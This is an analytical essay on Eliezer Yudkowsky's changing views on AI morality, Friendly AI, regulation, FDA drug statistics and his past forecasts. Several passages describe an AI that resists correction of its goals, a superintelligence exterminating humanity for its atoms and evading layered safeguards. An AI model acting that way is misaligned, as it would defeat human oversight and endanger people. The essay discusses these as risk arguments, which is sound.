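In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first step away from this belief to 2000. It occurred to him that even if life was meaningless, some people might prefer an AI not to kill them. He could easily answer that if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect their preferences either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to support a rival project, and he could not bear the idea of humans fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying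 for the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die even if life was meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want to take his help under false pretences. And he was a perfectionist whose theory now had a small flaw. So he began working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it found none of its own.

Bostrom had told Yudkowsky almost the same thing in 1998, and Yudkowsky had treated it as an opponent's position to refute. But in 2000 he thought of it himself and saw it as a flaw in a theory he wanted to perfect.

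Yudkowsky may have the order of events slightly wrong. His messages of March 2000 already discussed an AI that would carry out the instructions it started with, and he and Atkins did not found the institute until July. Atkins may have offered money earlier, or Yudkowsky may have thought of him later as an extra reason. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he says the reasons made no difference. He was now trying to work out in technical detail how to put a morality into a machine, and he got better at it with practice.

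### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute launched Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001. Readers often asked him whether an AI would follow its own goals instead of humanity's. He answered by asking where such goals would come from, since selfishness evolved in humans and would not appear in a program by itself. In 1997, by contrast, he had expected a superintelligence to get its goals from pure logic.

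Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes, so he wanted an AI that would help correct those mistakes. An AI that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, including a correction. He proposed that the AI treat Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows only imperfectly. If the AI is 90% sure its description of Friendliness is correct, and a plan has a 90% chance of fitting that description, then the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. Because its description might be wrong, the AI has a reason to keep asking the programmers questions and to avoid anything that would stop them from answering.

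This only works if the AI treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about Friendliness, and at first it believes their statements are evidence because they told it so. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular but didn't think the circularity would make the approach fail.

He had not entirely given up on objective morality. The design did not depend on it, but he wrote, "I'll take that if I can get it". He also still opposed regulation and "relinquishment", computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies. He expected Congress or a committee to impose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he doubted that a court could ever check whether an AI was Friendly. A ban would leave development to the countries and groups that ignored it.

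Those objections are serious, but he examined the alternative much less critically. He trusted the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. But people who are good at building AI may still be careless about safety or disagree with him that it is a problem.

Yudkowsky also had a new reason to hurry. More computing power makes AI easier to build, but not obviously easier to make Friendly. The longer the world waits, the less skill a careless project needs to build AI. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI becomes feasible, and he still wanted it before nanotechnology. This argument is better than his earlier ones because it accepts that care affects how the AI behaves, but it assumes that care takes little time. He expected Friendliness to take at most about a tenth as many programming hours as the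 rest of the AI, and he described this as a prediction of his own theory. One of that theory's main conclusions, that his design could handle any moral problem a human could, was "relatively recent as of April 2001", and he called it very tentative.

### An unadmitted retreat

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky describes himself in 2001 as gradually giving up his belief that a superintelligence would be moral, without admitting it. He told himself that Friendly AI was a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life was meaningless. Having this plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without feeling that the world was lost. He gave up his 1999 idea of a huge open-source project, but he still wanted to share everything openly and to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. After discovering that AI could be dangerous, he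 went back over his old arguments against banning technology.

*Creating Friendly AI* closely matches this account on policy, but it shows that he took the danger more seriously in 2001 than he later remembered. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that most forms of unfriendly AI could cause extinction. He also discussed an AI that exterminates humanity while turning the Solar System into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem. He did not present Friendliness there as insurance against an unlikely discovery about the meaning of life.

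Yet the commenter who had once shared Yudkowsky's old theory of morality remembers that Yudkowsky's home page still linked to it in 2001. If Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually, he may well have left both views up for a while.

### The break

Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he gave up his mistaken belief that a superintelligence would be moral when he understood what he calls an optimization process. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome without involving a mind. Each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

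This changed how he thought about goals. The device in his story produces whatever outcome it is set to produce, so nobody wonders whether it would choose a better goal if it were wiser, as people naturally do about a mind. He now saw intelligence the same way, as an engine that could steer the world toward any outcome.

Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run". This makes sense for a machine left to discover its purpose, because until it finds one, it can only collect things that would be useful for any purpose.

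The word "pointlessly" helps reconcile the memoir with his early messages. In 1998 he had accepted that the Powers might kill everyone, but thought humanity might die giving birth to something greater. Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he saw that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, he still believed the Singularity was invulnerable. He could imagine a superintelligence that killed everyone, but did not take seriously the possibility that nothing worthwhile would follow.

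He dates this realisation to late 2002 and says that his childhood technophilia "finally broke" then. He stopped and admitted that he was not ready to write code. That was hard to say in a field that gave credit for running projects, and he thinks this is partly why he had not said it in 2001. But he says the main reason was that he had not really believed that he could fail and that everyone would die as a result. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky adds that he threw out his old theories and took up probability theory and decision theory. From then on, he would accept a design only if he understood it well enough to see that there was no other way to do it.

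Yudkowsky warns that he isn't sure in what order these events happened, or even in which year. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of the change had come about a year earlier, and remembered being relieved when a document on Friendly AI came out in late 2000 or early 2001. The commenter may be thinking of Yudkowsky's decision to design for benevolence, which did come earlier.

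Another commenter quoted a message he wrote on 9 December 2002, around the time of the break. He supported research on enhancing human intelligence but said the institute worked on AI because nobody would fund enhancement and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". So even if he had stopped planning to write code by then, he had not given up on building an AI. The new way of thinking was certainly in place by May 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence".

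The New Statesman (2025) describes Yudkowsky as moving from ecstasy about superhuman intelligence to admitting that AI might be malign. By his own account, that admission was not enough to change his plans, and he continued much as before for more than a year after *Creating Friendly AI*.

### What he blames

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky names a double standard, rather than technophilia, as his ultimate flaw. He was good at refuting arguments but did not test his own position as strictly as he tested other people's. If he had, he would have found the gap in it. His reply to Bostrom is a clear example of this double standard.

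In *Raised in Technophilia*, he puts more weight on his contempt for technophobes and moderates. The two accounts are compatible, because that contempt helps to explain why he was less careful about arguments that favoured what he loved. A higher standard would probably have saved him from the mistake, as he says, but a weaker attachment might have too. He may prefer to blame his low standard because his readers can adopt a higher one.

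His record in 2001 suggests that technophilia deserves more of the blame than he gives it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. By then he was working hard on AI morality and had written a nearly book-length document about it, but his views on speed and regulation had hardly changed. He says in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he had preserved these attitudes from childhood. His pride in intelligence explains why he thought a superintelligence would be good, but he was already giving up that belief while he was still in a hurry to build one.

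## How the claims and forecasts compare with outside evidence

*Raised in Technophilia* contains few numbers, nearly all about medicines. Yudkowsky wrote that slow drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He was answering a commenter who had brought up thalidomide, a tranquilliser that harms unborn children. The commenter said it had deformed 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it.

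### The drug figures

Yudkowsky linked to his source without naming it. The figures almost certainly go back to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), a paper by the policy consultant Dale Gieringer. It estimated that, per decade, the FDA's extra caution prevented about 5,000 casualties and its delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a web page that argues against compulsory approval, quotes the passage correctly and may be the page Yudkowsky linked to.

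Both of the essay's figures are ten times too high. A rough check would have caught the mistake, because 5,000 casualties a year would mean the FDA was preventing a disaster the size of thalidomide every two years. But the mistake doesn't change the ratio between the figures, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on that ratio.

Gieringer based the 5,000 on a list of drug accidents between 1950 and 1980 that had each killed or disabled at least 100 people. Most of the harm came from three accidents abroad, involving thalidomide, an asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children, and a diarrhoea drug that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. The 5,000 therefore already includes thalidomide. If the United States had had the same casualty rate as other developed countries, it would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over the thirty years. That is 3,000 casualties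 a decade, so his figure is generous to the FDA.

To calculate how many deaths delay caused, he estimated, partly by asking doctors, that new drugs had cut the American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 between 1950 and 1977. His totals imply a population of about 200 million. Spread over 27 years, the improvement averages 3,700 to 7,600 fewer deaths each year than the year before. If every drug had arrived a year late, each year's death toll would have been higher by that amount, or 37,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade. He then adjusted this for the FDA's average review time. Reported averages range from 8 to 19 months.

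Gieringer admitted that his comparison was rough. Drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when its reviews were fairly quick, accounted for most of the lives saved. Doctors also made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until public campaigns more than a decade after the first approvals, so approving them a year earlier might have saved few people. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because it counts the harm from the FDA's whole review time but the benefit only from its extra strictness compared with foreign regulators, who reviewed drugs too. On the other hand, he left out non-fatal illness and all the drugs that regulation had stopped companies from developing.

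The commenter wumpus noticed that the figures also omit quacks who never apply for approval because they know they would fail. Gieringer's method can't count them because it compares the FDA with other regulators. He himself remarks that worthless and even harmful patent medicines have often sold extremely well. His numbers are a reasonable argument for a faster FDA but a much weaker one for ending compulsory approval, which he favoured replacing with warnings to patients.

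He also thought the FDA had been lucky with thalidomide. Approval might have added 10,000 to 19,000 American casualties, but more laboratory tests could easily have missed the danger, as 13 of 22 later animal experiments did. Delay worked because people in other countries had already taken the drug, and news of the birth defects came from Europe while the agency was still considering the application.

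### What newer studies find

Gieringer's estimate was 23 years old when Yudkowsky cited it in the present tense, and the FDA had changed a good deal by then. Since 1992, it had been able to charge drug companies fees in return for meeting targets for faster decisions. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues, who estimated that the faster decisions had saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

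The United States no longer lags behind Europe in approving drugs. Among drugs approved by both the FDA and its European counterpart, European approval came about a month later on average, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025). This figure is approximate because the study compared only the years of approval. For cancer drugs, the gap in review time is much larger. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe and colleagues, 2022) found a median review time of 200 days in the United States and 426 in Europe.

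This supports Yudkowsky's view that delay can kill more people than it saves. But it also shows that a regulator can become less cautious, because the FDA moved faster once Congress gave it a reason to.

The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. An earlier version of the paper put the best figure for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, because patients dying of an untreatable disease have little to lose. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lax. By the same reasoning, someone who is relaxed about most inventions should be very strict about one that might kill everybody.

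### What a record of survival can show

Emiya, who gave the example of the unsafe steam engine, also called it a huge mistake to generalise from medicines to all technology. When people misjudged earlier technologies, in either direction, they could usually correct the mistake. Two readers pointed out that the joke about cars and the saddle industry has some basis in history. Thom Blake said that several places in the United States had protected the horse trade by law, and Idan Arye said that early rules had made cars almost useless. Cars still replaced horses despite these restrictions. Thalidomide was a terrible accident, but it left most people unharmed and the world learned from it.

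An extinction would leave nobody to learn from it or record it. Even if we ignore this and treat survival as ordinary evidence, it can't rule out risks that nobody should accept. If each of a hundred new technologies had carried a 10% risk of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 40,000, so survival would be good evidence that the risks were below 10%. But if each had carried a 1% risk, the chance would have been 0.99^100, or about 37%, which is too high for survival to rule out risks of that size.

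Records can include near misses, though. When one commenter doubted that people would ever be stupid enough to destroy themselves by accident, Zubon mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Another reader, FrancesH, had learned about global warming at school and concluded that everyone might die. The people around her also believed in global warming but seemed to assume that things would turn out all right. If she was right about them, people don't need to love technology to assume that humanity will survive.

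### The optimists' reply

The optimists answer that refusing a technology can also cause a great many deaths. In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated this online with Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, whom he had known on the Extropians list in the 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides firmly with the optimists, reports More's argument that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that an AI with general intelligence might help to prevent it.

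This is a serious argument. Suppose that 1% of the people now alive die each year, which is slightly more than the real figure, and that advanced AI would save everyone who lives to see it. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 1% of the present population. Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept that delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by roughly ten points, which is impossible if the risk was only 5%. If the risk is close to 100%, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for any real chance of reducing it. Giving weight to future generations makes the case for delay much stronger. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and whether waiting would reduce it.

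The optimists think people can reduce the risk as they go. They proposed several layers of imperfect safeguards and a "technological immune system" that would include vaccines against biological threats. If four safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and they fail independently, all four will miss only one in 10,000. This approach works well for accidents and most diseases, but it is less convincing against a superintelligence, which could look for a plan that gets past all four at once. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 1999 to the idea that defensive nanomachines could stop nanomachines designed as weapons.

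Some participants also expected today's language models to be only tools for building something better, perhaps an AI whose reasoning people could inspect. That would resolve one of Yudkowsky's main worries, but only if such an AI comes first.

### What remains of his technophilia

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with the methods behind today's language models would kill everyone, because nobody can see how such systems work or why they do what they do. He said it could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. According to Mindplex, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project and doubts that merging with AI would keep people safe.

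Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war. In 1999 he planned to move his own AI project abroad or underground if governments banned the research, whereas he would now have governments destroy such a project.

But he is objecting to one technology, and the debate is little evidence of his attitude to other technologies. In 2008 he sided with the technophiles on vaccines, railways and most new drugs, and he can want to ban superintelligence without changing his mind about those. He also still believes, as he did at seventeen, that superintelligence would be more powerful than anything humans have made. He still seems to dislike middle positions, since he was not content with the partial safeguards that satisfied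 the others.

### The forecasts

His early forecasts can now be compared with events.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singularity in about 2025 | 1996 | AI is advancing very fast, but people still direct its development |
| Nanowar before 2015 | 1999 | No such war, and no general-purpose assembler |
| Seed AI becomes superintelligent in 2020 | 1999 | Not in 2020; AI now does part of the work of improving AI |
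| The Institute's own AI passes human level, probably in 2008 or 2010 | 2000 | The Institute never built one |

Yudkowsky's least accurate forecast was about nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 passage in which he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He mentioned a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, which pointed to about 2035, but thought recent laboratory results had overtaken it. The graph's date may also prove too early, but it was a better forecast than his. The commenter billswift shared his fears about nanotechnology, and recalled thinking in the late 1990s that a nanotechnological doomsday was about as likely as not.

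This error matters more than an ordinary wrong date because the forecast was central to his case for rushing AI. AI came first anyway. If he had built a superintelligence by 2010, he would have risked everyone's lives on what he called a coin flip, to prevent a war that was not imminent.

The forecasts about AI in general look better. The strongest systems can now finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is not yet the Singularity as he described it, but 2025 was not a foolish guess to make in 1996. He reached it at seventeen by extrapolating the growth of computing power. He later dropped that argument, but it was closer to right about the importance of computing power than his position in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, where he imagined a small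 team making a breakthrough in a basement. As Garfinkel points out, progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

### How far the record counts against him

Ben Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He admitted that he had picked bad predictions on purpose, and he listed the nanotechnology forecast first. He said it resembled the AI forecast because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon end humanity.

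One critic compared this to digging up someone's high-school essays. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The critic added that the Institute had called its date for AI a guess that depended on funding. Another reader replied that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a bad forecast from a person's record. That is true, but it also matters whether Yudkowsky learned from the forecast.

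Yudkowsky has written much more about why he overlooked the danger of AI than about why he was so sure of the danger from nanotechnology. In a later dialogue, he makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" and his dates. He says that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts, and that it is better to be plainly wrong than to hide behind a wide range. The first point is a weak excuse, since he was already using probabilities and had given nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. The second is fair, since he named years and anyone can now check his forecasts.

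Another commenter thought that a mixed record comes with working on a new subject, and that pointing in the right direction matters more than giving accurate probabilities. Events since 2022 have strengthened this defence, because Yudkowsky saw very early that AI would become powerful and that its makers might not control it. That doesn't show that he is right about extinction, and his record can never show it directly, because no one would be alive to confirm the forecast. But people can check the steps along the way. The first step for nanotechnology was a working assembler, which never came. Powerful AI is now arriving, and people disagree about what happens next.

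Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not really supported its main claim, since it did little to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience. He also said he should have explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind. But he stood by the charge of overconfidence and rejected the comparison with school essays, because very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working to prevent it.
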